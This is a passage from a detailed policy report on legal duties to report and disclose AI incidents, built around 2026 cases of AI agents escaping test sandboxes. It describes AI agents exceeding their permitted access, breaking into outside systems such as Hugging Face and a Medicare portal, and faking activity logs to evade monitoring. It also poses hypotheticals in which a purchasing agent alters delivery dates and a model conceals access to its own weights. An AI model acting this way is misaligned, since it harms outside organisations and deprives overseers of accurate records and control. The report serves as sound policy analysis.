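
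| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Cal OES |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Article 55, with the Code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office |
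| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority |

### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before that point. Because of these exclusions, it is unclear whether Article 55 covered the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, a question that The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* raises again.

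The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

The Act's text partly supports this reading. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that run code on another company's servers are plainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That describes a planned trial, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

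One of the Act's introductory recitals could also help either side. It says the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose internal agent harms outsiders would struggle to rely on this recital, but losing that defence would not prove that the company had placed the model on the market.

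If OpenAI had already made the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, available in the EU, the argument about unreleased models would not apply to that model's part in the breach. OpenAI might still argue that the agents were running an experimental version with its safeguards switched off.

People cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The question would then be whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach, rather than whether it should have reported it. No court has ruled on any of these arguments.

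Both readings of the exemption cause problems. If it ends only at release, a developer can run its newest and least understood model with few safeguards and not have to report to the AI Office when something goes wrong. If it ends whenever a model escapes, a company cannot know at the start of a test which rules will apply, and may have to follow reporting procedures for a model it had good reason to think was outside the Act.

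### Hugging Face under the state laws

OpenAI is a frontier developer and at least one of the models involved in the breach was a frontier model, so the dispute in California is about whether the breach falls into a category of incident that must be reported. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and nothing suggests $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could still apply.

At a state assembly committee hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his remark and the agency's later statement that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. Neither Snow's remark nor the agency's statement specifies which condition of the deception clause the breach failed to meet.

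California's AI law is broader than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests. The article says the law covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the deception clause requires no injury, and it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

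Arnold and Llerena examined the clause in July, before investigators had published their findings. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have simply used every available means to finish the task, and no public evidence at the time showed that the agents had tried to hide what they did.

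In late August, more than two weeks after Snow had given the state's view, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. Mission Local reports that they found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it much easier to argue that the first condition was met, but the clause also requires that the deception served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Altering a log to hide from OpenAI's security staff would meet that requirement, but altering it only to satisfy the program scoring the test might not.

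OpenAI probably cannot rely on the exclusion for evaluations, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill and was not designed to test whether agents would mislead the company running it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The case for reporting is that the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, and that about 700 agents took part. Against reporting, Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model's capabilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. The statute does not define how large an increase in risk is "material" or specify what to compare it with.

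OpenAI could therefore have defended either decision, and the argument for reporting became stronger after August. If the clause applied and the reporting period began on July 20, when the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, the California deadline was August 4. OpenAI had made the breach public by then, but a public statement does not replace a report to Cal OES.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. If the same event happened in 2027, their identical definitions would raise the same doubts, and OpenAI would have 72 hours to resolve them. A 72-hour period starting on July 20 would have ended on July 23, when OpenAI was still working out what had happened.

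### Hugging Face and the EU's AI Office

If Article 55 applied, the breach would fit the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, because agents had run code on Hugging Face's servers. The five-day deadline, counted from July 20, would have been July 25. The breach fits the Act's own definition of a serious incident less well, because the known harm to property was limited and Hugging Face found that other customers' models and datasets were unaffected.

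OpenAI voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the Hugging Face breach. Accounts of that disclosure do not show that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to report. It had signed the Code, which commits it to report serious incidents, and it could supply information without conceding that the Act covered an unreleased model. The Next Web reports that OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU about another event, in which its agents took over a German wiki, but that filing is not evidence of how OpenAI classified the breach.

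The AI Office reportedly judged the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked for more. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews article of October 14 that traced the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that her staff had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

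It is unclear when the requests went out. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 29 and lists almost the same subjects, without naming the recipients. Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted the two companies in October. There may have been two rounds, or Virkkunen may have been describing the August requests. The Commission can make a simple request or issue a formal decision requiring an answer, and Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has not said which it used here.

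Several outlets called this an investigation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) used that word and reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. In law, a request for information comes before formal proceedings. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December 2026 but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

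Among other things, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The answer matters if the Commission relies on its official's argument that an escaped model comes under the Act when it affects the EU market.

Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An operator cannot safely infer from this case that every escape from a test requires a report.

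### Late medicine and a falsified log

The purchasing agent's second change to a delivery date shows how the laws treat an injury. Suppose the change happens in 2027, and the company trained the agent's model using more than 10^26 operations. At 2 p.m. on Monday, March 8, staff learn from the clinic that two patients fell ill because their medicine was late, and they find the agent's change in the log.

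California's law covers both the company and the model. The event might be a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The agent entered a supplier's system without permission and without its operator's knowledge, which suggests a loss of control. The company might reply that it could have switched the agent off at any time, and that a dispatcher missed the wrong date. Neither point clearly defeats the claim, because the agent was outside its permitted task when it caused the delay. If the illness counts as bodily injury, it is safer to report the event and explain the doubts on the form.

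California's deadline would be March 23. In New York, if the model operates partly in the state, the 72 hours would end at 2 p.m. on Thursday, March 11, even if the lawyers were still discussing what "loss of control" means. If the agent had also changed other patients' deliveries and one of those patients was in imminent danger, the company would have until 2 p.m. on Tuesday to tell a suitable authority.

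If the patients were in the EU and their illness was serious, the company would have 15 days to report under the Code, also until March 23. If one of them had died, it would have ten days, until March 18. The company would first have to decide whether an unreleased model used in its purchasing office counted as being on the market. The patients' injuries weaken any claim that the agent was used only internally. Article 73 would probably not apply, because ordering supplies is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

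In the second event, a developer uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its own software. An engineer compares two sets of records and finds that the model has rewritten part of its activity log. Nobody is hurt, no data leaves the company, and no test is under way.

Whether a report is required depends on what the model was hiding. Suppose it had skipped a slow software check and written that the check had passed. That would be deceptive, and it might have misled the company's monitoring, but it would be weak evidence of increased catastrophic risk. Most developers would conclude that the state laws do not require a report.

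Suppose the model had given itself access to the servers that hold its own weights and then deleted the record. It would have deceived its developer and subverted the monitoring outside any evaluation. Its ability to conceal an attempt to reach its own weights would also give the developer a specific reason to think it could evade control. The case for a report in California would be strong even though the model had harmed nobody, and stronger than the case for reporting the Hugging Face breach. Yet if the weights never left the servers, the event would probably not be a serious incident under the EU's definition, and the unreleased model might be exempt anyway.

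| Event | State laws | EU Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | California says no; the deception clause is arguable | Disputed; 5 days if the Act applies |
| Late medicine, two patients ill | Probably reportable as a loss of control | 15 days if the illness is serious and the Act applies |
| Log hides a skipped check | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| Log hides access to weights | Probably reportable as deception | Probably not, unless weights were removed |

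An engineer who found the altered log might not know at first which version had happened. In New York, the reporting period could begin before the company was sure, as soon as it had enough facts for a reasonable belief. A developer that decides not to report should record which condition it thought the event did not meet and what new fact would change its decision. Otherwise it may not notice when later evidence, such as the findings about faked logs at OpenAI, is a reason to reconsider.

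### The federal position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents, though narrower duties may apply, such as the SEC's rule on material cyber incidents at listed companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure in October 2026, but the demand alone creates no legal duty. That would take a statute or a regulation made under one, and Congress has not passed a statute for this purpose. A company might still comply to keep the government's goodwill, and a federal contract could make disclosure binding on a supplier. The White House accord and the practices that NIST published with two other agencies are also voluntary. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI about the breach, with little success.

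The White House has also tried to limit the states' laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an executive order that is meant to do this through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to follow the state laws unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard for the most advanced developers, and notes that incoming majorities in Congress have promised federal legislation.

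A federal document could become binding through state law. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal version instead. After that, failing to meet the federal standard breaks California law, even if the standard is voluntary at the federal level. New York has a similar provision but also requires developers to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time. The Super Intelligence Force's demand would have to become a document with reporting requirements before either state could use it this way.

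### Arguments for and against narrow thresholds

Cal OES's defence of SB 53, that it was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable, has some merit. If five companies each reported the 1,018 monthly alerts in the earlier example, the regulator would receive about 61,000 reports a year, about 60,000 of them false alarms. Officials would face the same problem as each company's own staff, with less information about each case. A death or an injury is also easier to recognise than a "concerning" behaviour, so companies have less room to disagree about what they must report. Writing a report also takes time from people who may still be trying to stop the agent.

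Politics also narrowed California's law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and he signed SB 53 a year later. Wiener told KQED that he and Newsom had worked to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign. Wiener now believes the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible but hard to check, since the bill never became law.

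The main argument against narrow thresholds is that they produce reports too late. Governments will usually hear of mass deaths or $1 billion in damage without a required report. Arnold and Llerena argue that the deception clause also gets the order of events wrong, because a developer must establish deception and increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, while officials want reports partly to find out whether those things are present. In OpenAI's case, the finding about faked logs came from an investigation that began after the breach was public.

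Narrow and undefined thresholds also make compliance hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Cal OES receives no reports, it cannot tell whether there were no reportable events or developers decided that borderline events did not qualify.

A duty to report every anomaly would overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports, but a duty to report unauthorised access to another organisation's systems probably would not. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three such incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. Even if a closer search found ten times as many, officials could read 30 reports. This narrower rule would have covered both companies' incidents without anyone having to decide whether a model meant to deceive. It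 would have missed the model that hid its access to its own weights, because that model never left its developer's network.

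## Notifying the organisations and governments affected

The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU set out what an operator must report to officials and by when, but they largely let the operator decide when and how to tell an organisation its agent has affected. A report to a regulator does not help that organisation, which might be a supplier with the wrong delivery dates. In 2026, OpenAI's handling of a breach at an Australian government agency led to a political dispute over these decisions, and Australia now plans to regulate them.

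### When to call, whom to call and what to send

An operator that suspects its agent of entering someone else's system can call at once or check first. Calling at once risks a false alarm, which costs the recipient some work. Checking first costs whatever the recipient could have prevented in the meantime. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is correct, L the loss the recipient would avoid by hearing now instead of after the check, and F the cost of a false alarm. Calling at once is better on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when

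p > F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose the purchasing company's supplier would spend $3,000 searching its schedule, and an early warning of a real intrusion would save the supplier $57,000. The company should call if it thinks the chance of an intrusion is above 5%. If an early warning would save only $1,000, the threshold rises to 75%, and it makes sense to spend a few days checking first.

However, the operator rarely knows L and will tend to underestimate it because the loss falls on someone else. Uncertainty about L is therefore a reason to call sooner.

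The recipient can often help with the checking too, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it compared evidence with OpenAI.

Many organisations publish an email address for reporting security weaknesses, which suits a researcher's tip about a weakness nobody has used. If an intrusion has already happened, the operator should telephone whoever is on duty, then send a written notice. If nobody acknowledges the notice within an hour or two, the operator should try someone else.

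The operator needs to reach someone who can shut down a system and preserve its logs, usually the head of information security. If the recipient is part of a government, the operator should also tell the national cybersecurity agency, because the recipient may not pass the news on. The operator should send details of any unfixed weakness through a secure channel, since anyone who reads them could exploit it.

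A first notice should give the recipient enough evidence to find the event in its own logs. The recipient needs times with a time zone, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, and the names of the files or records it touched. An explanation of why the model behaved as it did can come later.

### What a first notice contains

The purchasing company could have sent the supplier this email after telephoning on March 18.

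> **To the head of security. Wednesday, March 18, 5:30 p.m. Eastern time**
> At 3:40 p.m. today our AI purchasing agent entered your scheduling system without permission and moved another customer's delivery back by three days. We suspended the agent at 4:25 p.m. We do not yet know how it got access or whether it changed anything else. The account it used and the order number are below. Please check today's changes, close that account and keep your logs. I am the incident lead, and you can reach me at any hour on the number below. I will write again at 9 a.m. tomorrow, whether or not we have learned more.
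> Ruth Keller

The supplier can act on this email although nobody yet knows why the agent did what it did.

The European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to regulators on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow a list of nine items in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code provide seven of the nine in their initial report, unless circumstances are exceptional, and note what they do not yet know.

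| First notice to the supplier | Initial report under the Code |
|---|---|
| What happened | The chain of events and the model involved |
| When | Start and end dates, approximate if necessary |
| What the agent touched | The harm, and who suffered it |
| Details to search for in the logs | A description of the material showing the model's involvement |
| Whether the agent has stopped | What the company has done or intends to do |
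| What the recipient should do | What the company recommends that the authorities do |
| What is unknown | A record of the missing information |
| A named contact | Not among the nine items |
| The time of the next update | Not among the nine items, but the Code requires one at least every four weeks |

The other two items can wait for later reports. One is a root-cause analysis, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. The other covers related patterns, such as data on near misses, which in the purchasing case could include the message the supplier's clerk threw away.

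An affected organisation, such as a supplier, needs its own notice, separate from the Commission's form. The supplier has to know right away which record to correct and whom to call, while the AI Office may study the case for months. It is easier to write the supplier's notice first and reuse its facts in the form.

The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect the template to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have boxes for this. It also has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date on which the company realised it had to report. These dates show an official how long the company took to notice the incident and how long it then took to recognise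 that it had to report it.

Outsiders often don't know when an incident was reported. Fortune (2026) reports that on September 7 the Commission confirmed it had received OpenAI's report about the German wiki its agents had taken over, but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI sent the report promptly.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

The Australian case is much better documented. On November 23, 2026, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline recorded in them.

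OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

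The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to July 18, a month later than the date in the documents. A similar error in a first notice would lead the recipient to search the wrong month of its logs.

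OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, Australian time, it emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The team described a "security vulnerability" and explained that an OpenAI model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen personal information or kept its access, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

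Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email the day it arrived. Its cybersecurity staff found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, September 11, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. On Monday they began checking whether the weakness was real, and the agency's head of information security told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". Staff confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, September 15. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian article based on a Reuters report, says the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, received an alert the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until around September 19, nine days after the email.

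| Interval | Length | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Mainly OpenAI, though Services Australia also missed the breach |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 35.5 hours | Services Australia, though OpenAI chose the inbox |
| First reading to the Prime Minister's office | About 7.5 days | The government |

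The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent anything. The documents show that an internal record of the breach existed by August 12. Of the 38 days between that date and the office learning of the breach, OpenAI accounts for 29 and the government for nine. OpenAI's share could be larger, because the record may have been created earlier.

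Responsibility for the first interval is the hardest to assign, because OpenAI ran the agent and had its logs, but Services Australia ran the portal. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

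OpenAI's choice of inbox caused a delay of a day and a half, even though Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock. The wording of the email may have caused a longer delay. Staff spent their first two working days of the next week confirming that the weakness existed, which is a sensible response to a stranger's tip. But OpenAI's agent had already used the weakness, so finding out what it had done was more urgent. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on September 22, 12 days after the email offering one. Information Age notes that the documents also detail delays by OpenAI, so the government may not be responsible for the whole wait.

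### OpenAI's reason for waiting

Albanese made the breach public on September 24, after speaking to Sam Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

At the hearing in Sydney on October 6, Kwon began by apologising. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and will add monitoring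 during the training of new models. He also told the committee that the company needed to use the right channels so that several parts of a government would hear of an incident.

OpenAI had some reason to be careful. By October it was searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. Sending that many notices on weak evidence could have led security teams to search for problems that didn't exist, and some might have taken the next notice less seriously.

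In the Medicare case, though, the extra time achieved little. OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking before it sent a notice, and the government still needed a briefing to understand what had happened. The weakness stayed open throughout, and someone else could have found it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if the true figure were 50 times Burke's, it would still be less than 29 days. OpenAI had also shown it could move faster when, in July, it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software the day after opening an incident.

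Another Australian case shows that a long delay does not guarantee a complete notice. A contractor to the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT containing the details of up to 3,000 people who had applied for help after floods. A person made this mistake, not an AI agent, but the authority faced the same choice about when to notify. It disclosed the breach more than six months later, explaining that it had wanted to contact everyone "accurately and completely". Its analysis was still unfinished, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. In the meantime, the applicants did not know to watch for misuse of their details.

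On August 12 OpenAI could have telephoned Services Australia and followed up with a three-sentence message. The message would have said that an OpenAI agent appeared to have entered the statistics portal early on June 19, that OpenAI was still checking what the agent had read, and that Services Australia should keep its logs and call a named person. Services Australia could then have closed the portal four weeks earlier than it did, and OpenAI could have sent the remaining facts as it confirmed them.

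An operator can address most objections to early notice through how it writes the notice. If it marks each statement as confirmed or suspected, it can correct a suspicion in the next update without appearing to have misled anyone. An operator with 100 cases can first call the organisations where a weakness is still open or an agent has altered something, and check the other cases a little longer. Government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A notice can prevent this worry by including the operator's plans for publication.

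Lawyers may still fear that an early notice will be used as evidence against the company. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code cannot bind an Australian court. An operator also cannot report an event it has not noticed, so no change in OpenAI's notification policy would have removed the first 54 days of delay.

### What OpenAI's leaders could have told governments sooner

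Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident about three weeks before that meeting, though Altman may not have known about it. If he knew, he could have told Marles in person. Otherwise, OpenAI had failed to escalate the incident internally as well as to notify Australia, because nobody had briefed its chief executive before he met a minister of a country whose systems its agent had entered.

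Fortune reports that Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar incidents, and that it had refused to answer. When the article appeared, three days before the email to Services Australia, OpenAI had told neither Ryan nor the agency, though it may have had good reason to tell the affected agency before a foreign legislator.

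### Anthropic and the visa forms

In October 2026, Anthropic told the US government about a less serious event. During internal tests, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The department did not process any of them, and the model did not hack the department's systems. Anthropic contacted officials on October 8, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on the American opinion site PJ Media. In a similar case that Anthropic described, a model could not use a practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there.

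The sources disagree about how late the notice was. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, says the model submitted 19 forms in August 2025 and one in May 2026, so most would have gone unreported for about 14 months. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places both batches in 2026. The official's account is probably more reliable because it is closer to the event. Neither article says when Anthropic found the forms, though in July the company began the review that uncovered most of its cases.

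Anthropic found its false tip to the Philadelphia police on September 28 and told them about it on October 7, nine days later. This case is a better comparison with OpenAI, which had waited at least 29 days to report an actual intrusion. Nine days is still slow for reporting a false lead in an unsolved murder case, and the delay did no harm mainly because a spam filter had already caught the message.

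Anthropic also told the White House that the activity had stopped. It has since cut off all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anyone receiving such a notification would probably ask about both points first.

Anthropic said the behaviour involving the visa forms had minimal impact, while the White House task force said the incidents involved unauthorised and fraudulent use of government systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, since 20 incomplete forms do little damage but filing false applications is a serious matter for a visa office. An operator would do better to leave such judgements out of a first notice and give the number of forms, the dates and the reference numbers, so that the office can find the records and judge for itself how serious the matter is.

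### The reporting duty Australia plans

On November 10, 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. One was to make it mandatory to report breaches and other harms caused by AI within a fixed time. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Albanese said national standards, due by the end of the year, would require a "proper mode of notification", so an email to a public inbox may no longer be enough.

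The duty is not yet law, and the government has not said how soon companies would have to report. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Guardian* article, says the review asked the government only to consider mandatory reporting, which could cover misbehaving models as well as intrusions by agents. Promptly notifying the government is one of six proposed obligations for AI companies. Others include letting independent evaluators test their models and publishing their safety frameworks.

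A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties had also written to Albanese asking for prompt reports with clear deadlines, according to another UA.News article. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting. The government expects parliament to pass legislation on AI standards in early 2027.

The review also proposed a new regulator and a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

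How much the duty helps will depend on when the notification period starts. If companies had 72 hours from when they first suspected that their agent had entered someone else's system, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about August 15. If they had 72 hours from when they verified the facts, OpenAI could have argued that its September 10 email was on time.

The government also has to fix its own process. According to 24-ore, the review's package includes guidance for agencies on escalating incidents. The nine-day delay in September shows why they need it. Even if OpenAI had written to the same inbox on August 12, the Prime Minister's office might not have known until August 21.

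## Deciding what to publish

Once the supplier and any authorities know what the purchasing agent did, the company still has to decide whether to tell everyone else. The law seldom settles this. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) judge that no incident so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in the US state laws. In most of the 2026 incidents, the operator decided what the public would learn, unless a victim, researcher or journalist spoke first.

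### What each form of disclosure lets outsiders check

The shortest form of public disclosure is a statement of a few sentences. On August 5, 2026, Meta said that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skills, had mistakenly left one of Meta's models connected to the internet, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service. The statement identified neither the model nor the other company (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Earlier that day The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal environment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Outsiders can compare such a statement with other reporting, but they cannot tell from it when the incident happened or how serious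 it was. Meta did promise a full retrospective, which people can ask for later.

An operator's reply to a journalist depends on what the journalist already knows. In September the *Wall Street Journal* asked Google about tests that Irregular had run in May. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, but declined to name the companies or the version of Gemini, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

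Developers also publish a system card with most new models, describing how they tested the model and what it did. If the card covers an incident, readers can compare it with the developer's test results. Anthropic, for example, had described milder forms of the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents in earlier cards. But a card comes out with the model, possibly months after an incident in testing, and an unreleased model may never get one. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing such findings outside its system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when.

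A technical report lets readers check the most, especially when two parties write about the same event. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared Hugging Face's 23-page report of July 27 with the update OpenAI published the next day. OpenAI named the software through which the agents had reached the internet, which Hugging Face had described only in general terms. OpenAI also said its models had broken into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name.

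Readers of even a long report have to trust the operator's explanation of why a model acted as it did, unless they can read the record of the run. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), for example, reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests built by Irregular. Anthropic argued that this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models had been told they had no internet access, and they kept describing the real systems they found as part of a simulation.

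Anthropic later withdrew much of that explanation. Its staff edited the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the targets were real, then reran the model from that point. It mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and published the transcript so that others could check. In the July post, Anthropic had also been reassured by a different model that stopped once it identified its target as real. When staff reran that model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck.

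The same doubt applies to Google's reply that Gemini "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it recognised a real company. That claim concerns three runs, and a model that stops only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three. Outsiders would need the transcripts, and preferably more runs, to tell such a model from one that stops reliably.

### How long the public waited

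Each lag in the table runs from the first day of the event. "Late July" means July 21 to 31, because Irregular contacted Google after OpenAI's July 21 announcement. Where a source gives only a month, the lag is a range.

| Case | Event began | Operator knew | Made public | Who revealed it first | Event to knowledge | Knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 9 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 11 days | 1 day |
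| Anthropic, three organisations | April, day unknown | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic | 85–114 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January, day unknown | August, day unknown | September | Anthropic | 6–8 months | Under 2 months |
| OpenAI, test with Irregular | Unknown | Probably late July | August 4 | OpenAI | Unknown | Probably 4–14 days |
| Meta, test with Irregular | Unknown | Probably late July | August 5 | The Information | Unknown | Probably 5–15 days |
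| Google, test with Irregular | May, day unknown | Late July | September 18 | *Wall Street Journal* | 51–91 days | 49–59 days |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | May 24 | Unknown, but "weeks" before publication | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Unknown | Probably 2 weeks or more |
| US Education Department website | June 17 | Unknown | September 25 | Transluce | Unknown | Unknown |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in it 12 days after the attack began. Every other case with a known starting date took at least three months to become public, as did the Medicare breach. In Anthropic's cases, most of that time passed before the company knew about the incidents, so a promise to publish faster would have shortened the delay by only days or weeks. But in Google's case, up to half of the delay came after Irregular had told the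 company.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the intrusion, so the figure mostly reflects how long OpenAI took to notice. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after noticing, but that is less impressive than it looks because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, found the three incidents the next day, and tried to contact the organisations on July 27, though it could not reach one at first. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search of 141,006 runs because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

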